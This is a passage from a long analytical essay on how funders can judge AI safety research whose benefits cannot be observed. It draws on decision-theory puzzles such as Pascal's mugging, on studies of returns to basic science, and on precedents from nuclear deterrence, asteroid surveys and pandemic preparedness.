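He also assessed the organisation, which had few impressive endorsements and no clear goals by which others could measure it. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, about 22% of that year's budget. He concluded that the research would most likely have no effect, and that any effect it did have would raise the risk. Some supporters had told him that the stakes justified a donation even if the probability of success was tiny. He rejected this argument and noted that the institute's leading figures did too.

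Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, read a draft and said he generally thought the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not answered clearly in writing. He then defended the institute as a good use of donations in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, answered the second objection. He and Muehlhauser argued that tool AI had its own safety problems and that comparing such designs was already part of the work.

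Four years later, Karnofsky had become an advocate of funding work on AI risk. He explains why in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had assumed that some group of experts understood the subject and had good reasons for ignoring the institute. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI and got the impression that their colleagues were largely uninterested in the risks, or afraid of seeming unserious if they discussed them, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing them. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* then got a much better reception than he had predicted, and no AI researcher he knew of responded to it with his distinction between tools and agents. He also learned that newer training methods might make agents easier to build than tools. Companies now sell AI agents, so his second objection has held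 up poorly.

Historical examples also changed Karnofsky's mind. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he says he used to be pessimistic about any project without feedback loops, in which people try something, see how it goes and adjust. He then came across many philanthropists and thinkers who seemed to have achieved a great deal mainly by reasoning. He tried to allow for people remembering successes better than failures, but he counted neither, so this is an informed impression rather than a success rate.

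He had changed his prior and his reading of the evidence, which didn't require giving up the Bayesian argument. He still thought it unwise to back an idea just because it was logical and had no obvious flaws. His case shows a drawback of a sceptical prior, since his doubts lasted through years when few others were funding the work. It doesn't show that the 2012 verdict on that organisation was wrong. By 2025 he was working at Anthropic, and in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer* he put the odds of advanced AI turning out well at roughly 50/50.

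### Pascal's mugging

The argument from a tiny chance of success resembles a puzzle that Yudkowsky named in 2007. Bostrom (2009) turned it into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will do this at 1 in 10 quadrillion. He values the wallet at one happy day, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Because Pascal values every extra day equally, he weighs an expected gain of 100 days against the loss of one and hands over the wallet.

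Most people think Pascal has made a mistake, but it is hard to say what it is. *Counting on numbers* (Baumann 2009) argues that the chance that the mugger will pay falls as the promise grows. This protects Pascal only if the chance falls at least as fast as the promise rises. If a promise ten times as large is half as credible, the mugger wins by promising more. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a "leverage penalty" (described in Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*). Because hardly anyone can decide the fate of *N* people, the probability of being in that position should be inversely proportional to *N*. Yudkowsky objected that this could rule out claims that deserve belief. For example, an astronomer who found an asteroid heading for Earth would have to distrust her own telescope. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own expected-value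 calculations, which is close to Karnofsky's argument.

A more drastic answer is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff, or to cap how good an outcome can be. Hayden Wilkinson argues against both in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). Fanaticism is the view that, for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough that a gamble on it at that probability is better than the certain benefit. A 99% chance of saving ten lives seems better than saving one for certain, and a 98% chance of saving a hundred seems better still. After 2,000 steps like this, the chance of success is about 1 in 540 million and the prize is enormous. Someone who would still rather save the one life must say either that one of the steps made things worse, though it barely changed the odds, or that a series of improvements can end in something worse than the start. Wilkinson accepts that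 fanaticism is unattractive but argues that the alternatives are worse.

### How small the probabilities are

A funder can leave this dispute unresolved if the probabilities are not tiny. In the main example, the $100 million grant has a 0.45% chance of producing a solution and lowers extinction risk by 22 in a million, or about 1 in 45,000. An American's chance of dying in a car accident this year is about 1 in 10,000, and people wear seat belts because of that risk. Pascal's probability was more than 200 billion times smaller than 1 in 45,000.

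Individual donations look worse, since by the same arithmetic $1,000 lowers the risk by about 1 in 4.5 billion. But EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares giving to such causes to voting in an election, which few people consider a Pascal's mugging. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin put an average American's chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election at about 1 in 60 million. Just as millions of votes together decide elections, many donations together could pay for a research programme with a substantial chance of success.

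This reply works as long as the case rests on people alive today. If the future holds a trillion lives worth $10 million each, the $100 million grant breaks even when it lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 billion, and no one can distinguish a reduction that small from zero. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* retells Bostrom's story with a mugger who relies on plausible facts about the long-term future instead of magic. A donor who finds that mugger's argument absurd has reason to distrust any grant that breaks even only when the trillion future lives are counted.

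A fairly large probability doesn't answer Karnofsky's objection either. The 0.45% came from an invented range of costs, and it could be too high or too low by a factor of a hundred.

### When the expected loss is infinite

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman reached a more extreme result about climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he asks how much a society should give up now to have one more dollar in an uncertain future. A dollar matters more to poorer people, and on a common assumption it matters 100 times as much to someone with a tenth of the income.

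Let the chance that incomes fall to a tenth of today's be 1 in 100, the chance that they fall to a hundredth be 1 in 1,000, and so on, with each tenfold drop ten times less likely than the last. The three mildest cases add 1, 10 and 100 to the expected value of the future dollar:

0.01 × 100 + 0.001 × 10,000 + 0.0001 × 1,000,000 + …

Under Weitzman's dismal theorem, the expected loss has no limit when the distribution of outcomes has a fat tail, meaning that as outcomes get worse, their probability falls too slowly to offset how bad they are. He argued that fat tails are hard to avoid because a limited record of past events can't show how variable the underlying process is, and there is no record at all of a catastrophe that has never happened.

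The climate economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. If each tenfold drop in income were 1,000 times less likely than the last, the terms would be 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, with a finite sum of about 1.1. The theorem also needs a dollar to become infinitely valuable as income approaches zero. Nordhaus thought this implausible, because people would then pay an unlimited amount to remove the smallest chance of ruin, and they don't.

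Weitzman accepted that a finite value of life makes the answer finite, though very sensitive to the value chosen. At $10 million a life, removing a 1% risk of death for all Americans is worth $34 trillion. An infinite value would not help a funder choose between projects, because every project with any chance of helping would have the same infinite value, including those no sensible person would consider. The argument supports only a warning that the worst cases can dominate the expected loss, and that the answer may depend on assumptions about those cases that no data can check.

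### Several catastrophes at once

Cost-benefit analysis normally judges projects one at a time. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that this can go badly wrong when the projects are large. In their model a society can avert catastrophe *i* by giving up a fixed share *τᵢ* of its income for ever, and would pay up to a share *wᵢ* to avert that one alone. On the same assumption about the value of a dollar as above, the best set of projects is the one with the highest value of

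(1 + *B*₁ + *B*₂ + …) × (1 − *τ*₁) × (1 − *τ*₂) × …,

where *Bᵢ* = *wᵢ*/(1 − *wᵢ*). The benefits add up and the costs compound.

Suppose a society faces three possible catastrophes. Averting each one is worth 20% of income and costs 18%, so each project passes its own test, and *B* is 0.25. Doing nothing scores 1. Averting one catastrophe scores 1.25 × 0.82 = 1.025, averting two scores 1.009, and averting all three scores 0.965. The best policy is to avert just one, and approving all three because each passed would be worse than doing nothing. Each project makes the society poorer, so the next sacrifice hurts more, and removing the next danger is worth less when fewer remain.

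This hardly matters for the $100 million grant or for Shulman and Thornley's package, which would cost about 0.14% of GDP a year. It matters for budgets like the 15.8% of GDP in Jones's baseline, because a country can't spend that much on each of AI, pandemics and nuclear war. With extinction, the interaction can also go the other way. Removing a 10% risk from AI adds 10 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival if there is no other danger, but only 9.5 points if there is a separate 5% risk from nuclear war, because nuclear war would destroy some of the worlds saved from AI.

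### Not knowing whether a grant helps or harms

The adjusted ratio of 31 is also weak because it relies on a log-normal distribution, which contains only positive numbers. The calculation therefore assumed that the grant could be nearly useless but not harmful. Ord made the same criticism of log-normal models of health charities, some of whose projects do harm.

If the grant has a 30% chance of doing as much harm as it would otherwise do good, the mean ratio falls from 31 to about 13. It falls to 1 when the chance of harm is about 48%. The grant therefore passes as long as the funder is slightly more confident that it helps than that it harms. But a funder may have no good reason to put the chance of harm at 45% rather than 55%.

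Philosophers use the term "cluelessness" for not knowing whether an act's long-run effects will be good or bad overall. Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) distinguishes a simple form from a complex one. In the simple form, there is no reason to expect good effects more than bad ones. Helping somebody across a road slightly changes the traffic, and so perhaps who meets whom and which children are born over the next few centuries. The help might lead to a tyrant's birth, but it is just as likely to prevent one, so the two possibilities cancel out. In the complex form, there are real reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Safety research is often like this. A better method of controlling AI models might prevent a disaster, or it might persuade a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. Those two possibilities don't cancel out just because both are uncertain.

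Some philosophers would represent such a belief as a range of probabilities instead of a single number. If the chance that the grant helps is between 45% and 55%, and it would otherwise do equal harm, the expected benefit before any Bayesian discount ranges from minus $7.6 billion to $7.6 billion. Expected value then doesn't determine whether to make the grant. Others reply that people have to act anyway and should go by their best guess, even one as weak as 51%.

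Cluelessness is also a problem outside AI. Greaves raises it about bed nets, because saving children's lives also changes population size, which has long-term effects nobody can add up. But bed nets have a large, measured benefit to set against the unknowns, while for much safety research the main effect is itself one of the unknowns. A funder can reduce the problem by preferring work where the arguments for expecting harm are weak, such as plans for responding to AI incidents. It can also pay people who think a project is dangerous to make their case before it decides on the grant. Karnofsky made such a case unpaid in 2012, when he argued that the Singularity Institute's research was more likely to raise the risk than to lower it.

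## Basic science: defending research before its uses are known

Karnofsky changed his mind about projects without feedback after reading about historical successes, but he never counted the failures. Basic science, which is research done to understand nature rather than to solve a particular problem, offers a better test. The US government has knowingly funded it on a large scale since the 1940s, and economists have estimated the return on the whole effort, including the failures.

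### Vannevar Bush's case

Vannevar Bush ran the US government's research office during the Second World War. In November 1944 President Roosevelt asked him how the government should support research once the war was over. Bush (1945), in *Science—the Endless Frontier*, argued from four premises:

1. New medicines, products and weapons depend on new basic knowledge.
2. Some basic research is certain to prove useful, though nobody can predict which.
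3. Companies and private donors will not pay for enough of it.
4. The United States can no longer rely on other countries to do it.

He concluded that the federal government should pay, and should leave the choice of subjects to the scientists.

Bush called basic knowledge "scientific capital", a stock that doctors and engineers draw on. Most of his evidence came from the Second World War. The US Army's death rate from disease had fallen from 14.1 per thousand in the First World War to 0.6 in the Second, which he attributed to a backlog of earlier research. Many of the physicists who led the work on radar had been studying the atomic nucleus before the war. These examples show that basic research can matter greatly, but Bush chose them because they were successes. And penicillin, his best-known case, reached the troops in time only because the government organised its development and production.

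Bush was surely right that some fraction of research projects would produce something useful, even if no one could predict which ones. An insurer can't predict which houses will burn either, but its records show roughly how many will. Bush had no such records, so his fraction could be one in ten or one in ten thousand. If a project costs $100,000 and a useful discovery is worth $50 million, the spending breaks even at one success in 500.

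Bush reported that between 1930 and 1940, research spending by industry and government, nearly all of it on applied research, rose from $140 million to $309 million a year. Spending by universities and research institutes, which did most of the basic research, rose from about $25 million to $35.5 million. He thought companies were under too much commercial pressure to fill the gap, an argument that Nelson and Arrow later turned into economic theory. He admitted that federal grants would drive out some private money but thought the risk worth taking.

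The premise about other countries was the weakest. Bush pointed out that American industry had advanced in the nineteenth century by building on European discoveries, which suggests that a country could prosper on science it had not paid for. He argued that this no longer held because the war had ravaged Europe and technology now depended more closely on new science. The first reason was true in 1945 but would become less so as Europe recovered.

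Bush proposed starting at about $10 million a year and rising after five years to about $50 million, some 0.02% of GDP. He didn't derive these sums from the value of the discoveries. For medical research, he considered how much medical schools and universities could use well, which he thought was no more than $5 million in the first year and perhaps $20 million a year later on. He thought the real limit was the number of trained scientists. The war had left the country short of about 150,000 science and technology graduates, so he endorsed a further $30 million a year for scholarships and fellowships.

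Bush also wanted funding commitments of five years or more, because research stops being basic if the funder expects quick results. The new agency would answer to the president and Congress, and auditors would check its accounts, but nobody would judge the research by the standards of a production line. Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950 on roughly these lines. France Córdova, then the foundation's director, says in a foreword to the anniversary edition of Bush's report that the foundation has supported more than 230 Nobel Prize winners at some point in their careers. That is an impressive record, though some of them would no doubt have found the money elsewhere.

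Bush described basic research as work done without thought of practical ends. In *Completing the Bush Model*, Donald Stokes notes that many people have taken this as a definition. He thought it left out research that seeks both understanding and practical use. His example was Louis Pasteur, who worked out how microbes cause fermentation partly because brewers and winemakers were losing their product. Much AI safety research also seeks both. For example, a researcher who studies how a model represents a false statement wants to understand the model and to detect when it is lying.

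### Tracing inventions back to their sources

By the 1960s the Defense Department wanted to know what it had gained from the roughly $10 billion it had spent on science and technology between 1945 and 1963. *Project Hindsight* (1969), by the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, covers 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris missile, the Mark 46 torpedo, a night-vision scope and a transport aircraft. Teams of scientists and engineers looked for features that each system's predecessor had lacked. They asked the designers where an idea had come from, then asked each source in turn until they reached the originator.

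Each new idea, together with the work that tested it, counted as one event. The teams had about three months per system and did not trace events from before the end of the war. They documented 710 events, of which 91% were technology and 9% science. Nearly all the scientific events came from people working on a known practical problem. Only two events, or 0.3% of the total, came from undirected basic research.

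The department released a preview in 1966 that caused a controversy. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), the controversy may have changed the content of the later reports. AIP's *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study* reports that federal officials doubted the findings had much bearing on basic research in general, but considered using the same methods to study it.

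The National Science Foundation then commissioned its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES. TRACES examined the origins of five civilian innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials used in computer memory) and matrix isolation, a technique for studying unstable molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas. It went back as far as the 1850s, and about 70% of the events it found were "nonmission" research, done with no particular application in mind. This research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

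People often attribute the disagreement to the different lengths of time the studies covered. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine reports TRACES figures that can be used to check this. Twenty years before an innovation, 70% of the nonmission events had already happened, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones. For every 100 events in TRACES, 70 were nonmission, and a study that looked back only 20 years would find 21 of those. It would also find at least 19 of the other 30, assuming that development work came no earlier than mission-oriented research. The nonmission share would therefore fall from 70% to about 53%, or to 41% if all the other 30 events were recent.

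Some of the weapons had a shorter window. The Navy made the main technical decisions about Polaris, for example, in 1957. But even a ten-year window would leave the nonmission share at 26% or more, far above 0.3%. The window therefore explains only part of the disagreement, and the rest must come from how the two groups chose and classified their cases.

Hindsight's teams compared each weapon with its predecessor, so they left out any science that both had used. They also classed the development of a new material as technology, while according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, TRACES could have counted some such work as nonmission research. TRACES, in turn, chose innovations that favored basic science. Two of them, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, are research tools, so it is hardly surprising that they grew out of basic science.

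Both groups also gave every event the same weight. The transistor was one of the few events that Hindsight credited to basic science, and it counted the same as a small improvement to a torpedo. If a study found 99 improvements worth $1 million each and one discovery from basic science worth $10 billion, basic science would account for 1% of the events and 99% of the value.

The final Hindsight report is more careful than its reputation suggests. It says that the study did not examine the role of basic science, and that people who didn't know wave mechanics would hardly have invented the transistor. It adds that engineers constantly use the laws of Newton and Maxwell, which they learned as students, so much of the benefit of old basic research reaches industry through teaching. A trace that starts in 1945 can't detect that benefit.

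The Defense Department also wanted the project to produce a ratio of the value of the department's research to its cost, but the project never did. Engineers could test the weapons, but the analysts couldn't divide up the credit for them, because the same advance often went into several systems and a system's improvement came from many advances working together. TRACES has no such ratio either. Both studies began with successful inventions and worked backwards, so neither could measure how much research had led nowhere or show whether research as a whole was worth funding.

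### Knowledge for its own sake

Particle physicists have sometimes defended their work without promising any use. In April 1969 Robert Wilson, the first director of the laboratory now called Fermilab, asked Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to fund a $250 million particle accelerator. Senator John Pastore asked whether it had anything to do with national security. According to Fermilab's *Some Words of Wilson*, Wilson replied that it would do nothing for the country's defence "except to make it worth defending", and compared the new knowledge to painting, sculpture and poetry.

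Congress approved the money, although the American Physical Society says some members had been sceptical about paying so much for a machine with no clear benefit to the national interest. Wilson's speech may have had less effect than physicists tend to believe, because Pastore was already on his side, according to the quotations site WIST. *Protons and Pistols*, in Scientific American, credits Wilson with finishing the laboratory on time and under budget.

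His argument removes the measurement problem because, if knowledge is the goal, a discovery is both the output and the outcome. It does not establish how much a discovery is worth. The accelerator cost about $1.25 per American. Many people would pay that to learn what matter is made of, just as they pay for museums they seldom visit.

The Superconducting Super Collider had a much higher price. President Reagan approved it in 1987, and the plan called for a ring 87 kilometres around under the Texas prairie. The cost estimate rose from $4.4 billion to about $11 billion, or $43 per American, roughly nine times the price per American of Wilson's machine after inflation. Congress cancelled the project in October 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion and dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel. The case for knowledge had not changed since 1969, but the Cold War had ended, Congress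 was trying to cut the deficit, and the project had received little of the foreign money its backers had counted on. Some physicists in other fields also argued that the same money would do more good in smaller laboratories.

In 2012 researchers at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, found the Higgs boson, a particle that the Super Collider's designers had hoped to find. By cancelling the Super Collider, the United States lost time, prestige and the chance to study collisions at higher energies, but Americans can still read CERN's results like anybody else.

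Wilson's defence does little to support safety research. Someone may want to fund a theorem about the behaviour of very capable AI systems because it is beautiful, but it then has to compete for funding with every other beautiful theorem. A safety funder who accepted the argument would also lose the main reason for turning down interesting work that does nothing to lower the risk.

### Estimates of the return

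Economists have since found ways to include the failures that Hindsight and TRACES left out. Benjamin Jones (not the Jones who modelled spending on AI risk) and Lawrence Summers, in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020), consider the whole economy at once. Suppose the United States stopped all research and development for one year. It would save the money, about 2.7% of GDP. It would also miss one year's growth in income per person, about 1.8%, and stay that much poorer in every later year. With *g* for growth, *r* for the discount rate, and *x*/*y* for research spending as a share of income, the benefit per dollar is

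(*g*/*r*) / (*x*/*y*) = (1.8%/5%) / 2.7% = 13.3.

A dollar of research therefore returns about $13. The denominator includes every failed project, and nobody has to trace a single invention.

The weakness is the assumption that all growth in income per person comes from research. If half of it does, the return is $6.70. If the benefits also take ten years to begin, discounting lowers the return to about $4, which is still high. The calculation gives an average for public and private research together, so a government can't use it to work out what the next dollar of basic research would return. It also doesn't subtract the cost of dangers that research has created, including nuclear weapons.

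Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens estimate the effect of government research alone in *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023). They used the postwar budget histories of five large federal agencies to identify changes in research spending that were not caused by the state of the economy, such as the reaction to the launch of Sputnik. This matters because governments may spend more on research when the economy is doing well, which would distort a simple comparison of research budgets with later growth. After an increase in non-defence research, productivity in private business rose, but only after many years. They put the return at 150% to 300%, and at 140% to 210% in a later version. A return of 150% means that each dollar added to the stock of public research raises output by about $1.50 a year.

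This design comes closer to showing what the spending caused. But there have been few large budget changes, and much else affects an economy in the decade after each one, so the exact percentages are less certain than the conclusion that the return was high.

In medicine, researchers can follow individual grants. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) scores applications and funds them roughly in order until the money runs out. An application just above the cutoff in one field may be no better than one just below it in another, so some fields get extra money more or less by chance. *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) used these chance differences and found that an extra $10 million of NIH funding led to 2.7 more patents by companies, and that more than half of those patents concerned a different disease from the one funded. This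 is good evidence for Bush's claim that useful results come from unexpected places.

*What if NIH had been 40% smaller?* (Azoulay, Clancy and colleagues, 2025) examined 557 drugs that US regulators approved between 2000 and 2023. It used old review scores to identify the grants NIH would have rejected with a budget 40% smaller, then searched each drug's patents for links to those grants. Patents on 14 drugs (2.5%) directly acknowledged such a grant, and patents on 286 drugs (51%) cited at least one paper that such a grant had supported.

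This comes close to measuring the marginal return, the extra good done by the next dollar, because these are the grants a smaller budget would have lost. It also suggests that the grants reviewers ranked lower were still valuable. But the result varies twentyfold depending on how a link is defined, and neither figure is the number of drugs that patients would have gone without. A company may cite a paper it did not need, and another funder might have supported some of the same work. On the other hand, a drug may depend on a discovery that its patents do not mention.

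### How far the comparison with safety research goes

Together these studies make a strong case that funding research before its uses are known can be sound policy. The return to public science was high even though reviewers couldn't predict which grants would matter, so not knowing what a safety project will achieve is not a good reason to refuse it. Bush wanted steady funding and free choice of subject because training takes years and useful ideas come from neighbouring fields, and both are also true of safety research.

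The percentages measure income, productivity, patents and drugs, so they don't apply to safety research, which aims at none of these. A funder who quotes the $13 return to support an alignment grant is relying on the success of semiconductors and vaccines.

Averaging across projects is also less reliable for safety research. Bush could be confident that some basic research would pay off because there was so much of it, in many fields and with many possible uses. Suppose that 100 safety projects each have a 2% chance of success. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 87%. But suppose that all 100 depend on one assumption about how advanced AI will work, which has a 20% chance of being true, and that each project has a 10% chance of success if it is. Each project still has a 2% chance, but the probability of at least one success is only 20%. Safety funders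 can raise this probability by backing approaches that rest on different assumptions, but they still have only a few outcomes to aim at, while a discovery in physics may be useful in any industry.

Basic research can also take a long time to be used. Hindsight found that basic research directed at a known problem took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. In TRACES, 85% of the nonmission research was complete ten years before the innovation. If dangerous AI systems arrive within ten years and follow the same pattern, most of the basic research that will help has already been published, and new money would do more good if spent on applying it. Software research may move faster than weapons research, so a funder shouldn't assume that the delays will be the same for AI.

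The delay matters less in ordinary science because unused knowledge keeps its value. Quantum mechanics had been available for about 20 years when physicists at Bell Labs used it to make the transistor, and it would have been just as useful ten years later. But a method for preventing a catastrophe is worth nothing if it arrives afterwards. If theoretical work needs 20 years to mature, and there is a 30% chance that the danger comes later than that, the funder should count only 30% of the work's value.

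Funders could copy part of Hindsight's method. A team could take 20 safeguards that AI companies now use, identify what is new in each, and trace those ideas to their sources. This would show whether useful ideas tend to come from companies, universities or independent groups, and how long they take to reach a product. Like Hindsight, it would miss research that has not yet been used, and it wouldn't show whether the safeguards had lowered the risk of catastrophe.

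Fieldhouse and Mertens found a clear gain in business productivity from civilian science but not from defence research. The government was paying for security, which productivity statistics don't measure, so few people would conclude that the defence research was a waste of money.

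## Deterrence, asteroids and pandemics: paying for events not to happen

If a country buys nuclear weapons to prevent an attack and no attack comes, it can't tell whether the weapons were the reason, but it still has to decide how many to buy. Governments face similar decisions about searching for asteroids and keeping vaccine factories ready for a pandemic. Officials in these fields used things they could count or calculate as substitutes for the outcome, and some substitutes worked much better than others.

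### How many nuclear weapons are enough

In the 1960s the US Defense Department's Systems Analysis Office weighed what different forces could do against what they cost. Alain Enthoven, who ran it, and his colleague K. Wayne Smith described its work in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). The main purpose of the nuclear force was to deter the Soviet Union from attacking. Nobody could measure how deterred the Soviet leaders were, so the analysts instead calculated how much of the Soviet Union the US could destroy with the weapons that survived a Soviet attack.

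According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the book, officials decided that the force was sufficient if it could destroy 20 to 25% of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, a capability they called "assured destruction". The analysts then calculated the damage from different numbers of delivered warheads, each equivalent to one megaton (a million tons of TNT). Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, gave the figures to Congress, and the Natural Resources Defense Council later included his calculations in a report on US nuclear war plans.

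| Delivered one-megaton warheads | Soviet deaths | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 million | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 52 million | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 74 million | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 96 million | 39% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 116 million | 47% | 77% |

Two hundred delivered warheads meet both parts of the criterion. Warheads beyond the first 400 destroy almost no additional industry. Deaths level off less clearly. Each doubling of the number of warheads adds between 6 and 9 percentage points to the share of the population killed, roughly the logarithmic pattern that Cotton-Barratt expected in research. But the average share killed per warhead still falls from 0.15% for the first 100 to 0.01% for the last 800.

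A country has to own more warheads than it expects to deliver. If half survive an attack, 80% of those work and 80% of those get through, it needs 1,250 to deliver 400. Even so, Leitenberg (2026) observes that both superpowers long ago had more than enough to absorb any plausible losses. The analysis identified a reasonable place to stop, but they kept building. The US stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967, though many were small battlefield weapons.

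Little evidence supported the criterion. Enthoven and Smith called it a "judgment reached by the Secretary of Defense" and accepted by the president and Congress. Nobody knew that losing 20% of their people would deter the Soviet leaders but losing 10% would not. A 10% criterion would have required fewer than 100 delivered warheads, and a 40% criterion more than 800. The chosen figures also lie close to where the curve for industry flattens, so the department may have picked them partly because more weapons would have added little.

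Other critics doubted that a president would destroy Soviet cities in reply to a small attack, because doing so would invite the destruction of American cities. By the mid-1970s, declared US policy was moving towards "flexible response", or limited nuclear war. The chairman of a US congressional hearing reported that some strategists thought this made nuclear war more likely.

Planners who wanted to destroy Soviet weapons as well as cities also lost the natural limit on how many warheads they needed, because the list of targets could keep growing. Leitenberg explains that cities and factories stay where they are, so the damage depends mainly on the attacker's arsenal. The result of an attack on weapons depends on both sides' forces, and every new missile on one side gives the other side a new target. When the Senate considered a treaty limiting the United States to 3,500 strategic warheads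 in the 1990s, General John Shalikashvili defended the limit on the grounds that this many warheads would still threaten a broad enough range of targets.

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is weak evidence about how likely such a war is. If the chance were 1% every year, there would still be a 45% chance of going 80 years without one. This record is strong evidence only against yearly chances above about 4%. Analysts have no frequency to measure, so they have to collect opinions. For example, a Johns Hopkins APL report on nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk includes a table of individual estimates of its probability.

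### Judging defence by what it costs

NATO has used a simpler measure, the share of GDP spent on defence. In 2014 its members agreed to aim for 2% within ten years. At their summit in The Hague in June 2025 they raised the target to 5% by 2035, with at least 3.5% for core military needs and up to 1.5% for related spending, such as infrastructure and cyber defence.

These percentages measure an input. A country with a GDP of $500 billion that spends $9 billion on defence is at 1.8%. If a recession cuts its GDP to $450 billion, it reaches 2% without spending any more. NATO also counts military pensions, so a country can move towards the target by paying retired soldiers more.

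The measure is still useful against free-riding, because every member can see what the others pay. Only three members met the 2% target in 2014, but by 2025 NATO expected every member with armed forces to meet it. Russia's invasion of Ukraine probably explains much of the increase, but the target gave governments a common figure to hold each other to. A rule that AI developers must spend a tenth of their research budgets on safety would have similar strengths and weaknesses. Regulators could check whether developers complied, but developers could do so by relabelling work they already do.

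### Counting the asteroids that are left

Asteroid surveys have a much better substitute for the outcome, which is the share of asteroids found. Once astronomers have calculated that an asteroid's orbit will miss the Earth for the next hundred years, it no longer adds to the estimated risk for that period. The remaining risk comes from asteroids that nobody has found. Suppose asteroids of a certain size would kill 100 people a year on average. If astronomers have found 90% of them and none is on course to hit the Earth, the expected toll also falls by about 90%, to 10 a year.

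*NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards*, a report by the agency's inspector general, describes the goals set for finding these objects. In 1994 a House committee asked NASA to catalogue, within ten years, the asteroids and comets larger than 1 km that cross the Earth's orbit. NASA later aimed to find 90% of near-Earth objects of that size by the end of 2008. In 2005 Congress added a goal of cataloguing 90% of those at least 140 metres across by 2020.

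NASA now counts 874 asteroids larger than 1 km and estimates that about 50 remain undiscovered, so about 95% have been found. It has found 11,373 larger than 140 metres and estimates that 14,000 remain, so that survey is about 45% complete. Kelly Fast, NASA's planetary defence officer, put the share of these smaller asteroids found at about 40% in February 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026).

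NASA badly missed the second goal, partly for lack of money. SpaceNews reported the National Research Council's finding that the agency was spending $4 million a year on surveys, too little to meet the deadline. But anyone can see that NASA missed the goal and by how much, whereas a count of AI safety papers could never show a failure so clearly.

The 140-metre threshold came from a cost-benefit analysis, NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003). Its team estimated that undiscovered objects would still cause about 300 casualties a year after 2008, averaged over a very long time. About 30% of this risk came from large impacts that would disrupt the global climate, 53% from tsunamis and 17% from smaller impacts on land. Finding 90% of the hazardous objects larger than 140 metres would reduce the average to fewer than 30 casualties a year.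 The search would take 7 to 20 years and cost between $236 million and $397 million, depending on the telescopes.

The team valued a life at $1.6 million worldwide by scaling down a US figure of about $7 million in proportion to income. At that value, avoiding 270 casualties a year is worth about $430 million a year, more than the entire cost of the search. A later team used a comparable method for NASA's *Report of the NEO Science Definition Team* (2017). According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *New report assesses status of detecting near-Earth asteroids*, the later team confirmed that finding the larger asteroids would remove most of the risk.

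The 2003 figures also show how different average and marginal returns can be. A one-metre telescope in Hawaii would cost $35 million and return $4.1 billion over ten years, or $119 per dollar. A one-metre telescope in a Venus-like orbit around the Sun would cost $328 million and return $4.4 billion, or $13.30 per dollar. The extra $293 million for the space telescope would therefore bring about $230 million of extra benefit, or 80 cents per dollar. Over 100 years, the extra spending would return about $47 per dollar, because a more complete catalogue remains useful after the search ends. A funder could not make this comparison without a measure of how much risk each telescope removes.

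One weakness of the calculation is that it uses "casualties" from tsunamis as a proxy for property damage. Another is that the team assumed people would deflect any asteroid found many years before impact. NASA changed the path of a small asteroid in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into it, but space officials say that no deflection system is ready for use. If deflection worked only half the time, the benefit of the catalogue would fall by half, but by the team's estimates it would still be well above the cost.

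AI safety has no equivalent of the asteroid catalogue. The large asteroids are a nearly fixed population, they follow known laws, and searching for them doesn't change their orbits. Nobody knows how many ways an AI system could fail dangerously, and each new model may add more. Researchers who have found 90 faults therefore can't tell whether that is 90% of the total or 1%.

Researchers could estimate part of the total number of faults in a model by having two teams search it independently. If one finds 40 faults, the other finds 50, and 20 appear on both lists, the usual estimate is 40 × 50 / 20 = 100 faults. This assumes that all the faults are about equally easy to find, but the most dangerous ones may be those that neither team knows how to look for.

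### What the record of past pandemics can support

Historical records show how often pandemics happen and how many people they kill, although pandemics don't come from a fixed population as asteroids do. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, used data on epidemics since 1600 to estimate how severe they tend to be. To estimate how often epidemics arrive now, they used only the most recent 20 years of data, because medicine and the environment have changed. They estimated that a pandemic at least as deadly as Covid-19 has about a 1% chance of occurring in any year.

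One estimate puts the expected cost of pandemics at $712 billion a year, counting deaths, lost output and lost schooling. Deaths, valued at $1.3 million per life worldwide, account for 73% of the total. The estimate of lost output is based on only five epidemics, but lost output makes up just 16% of the total.

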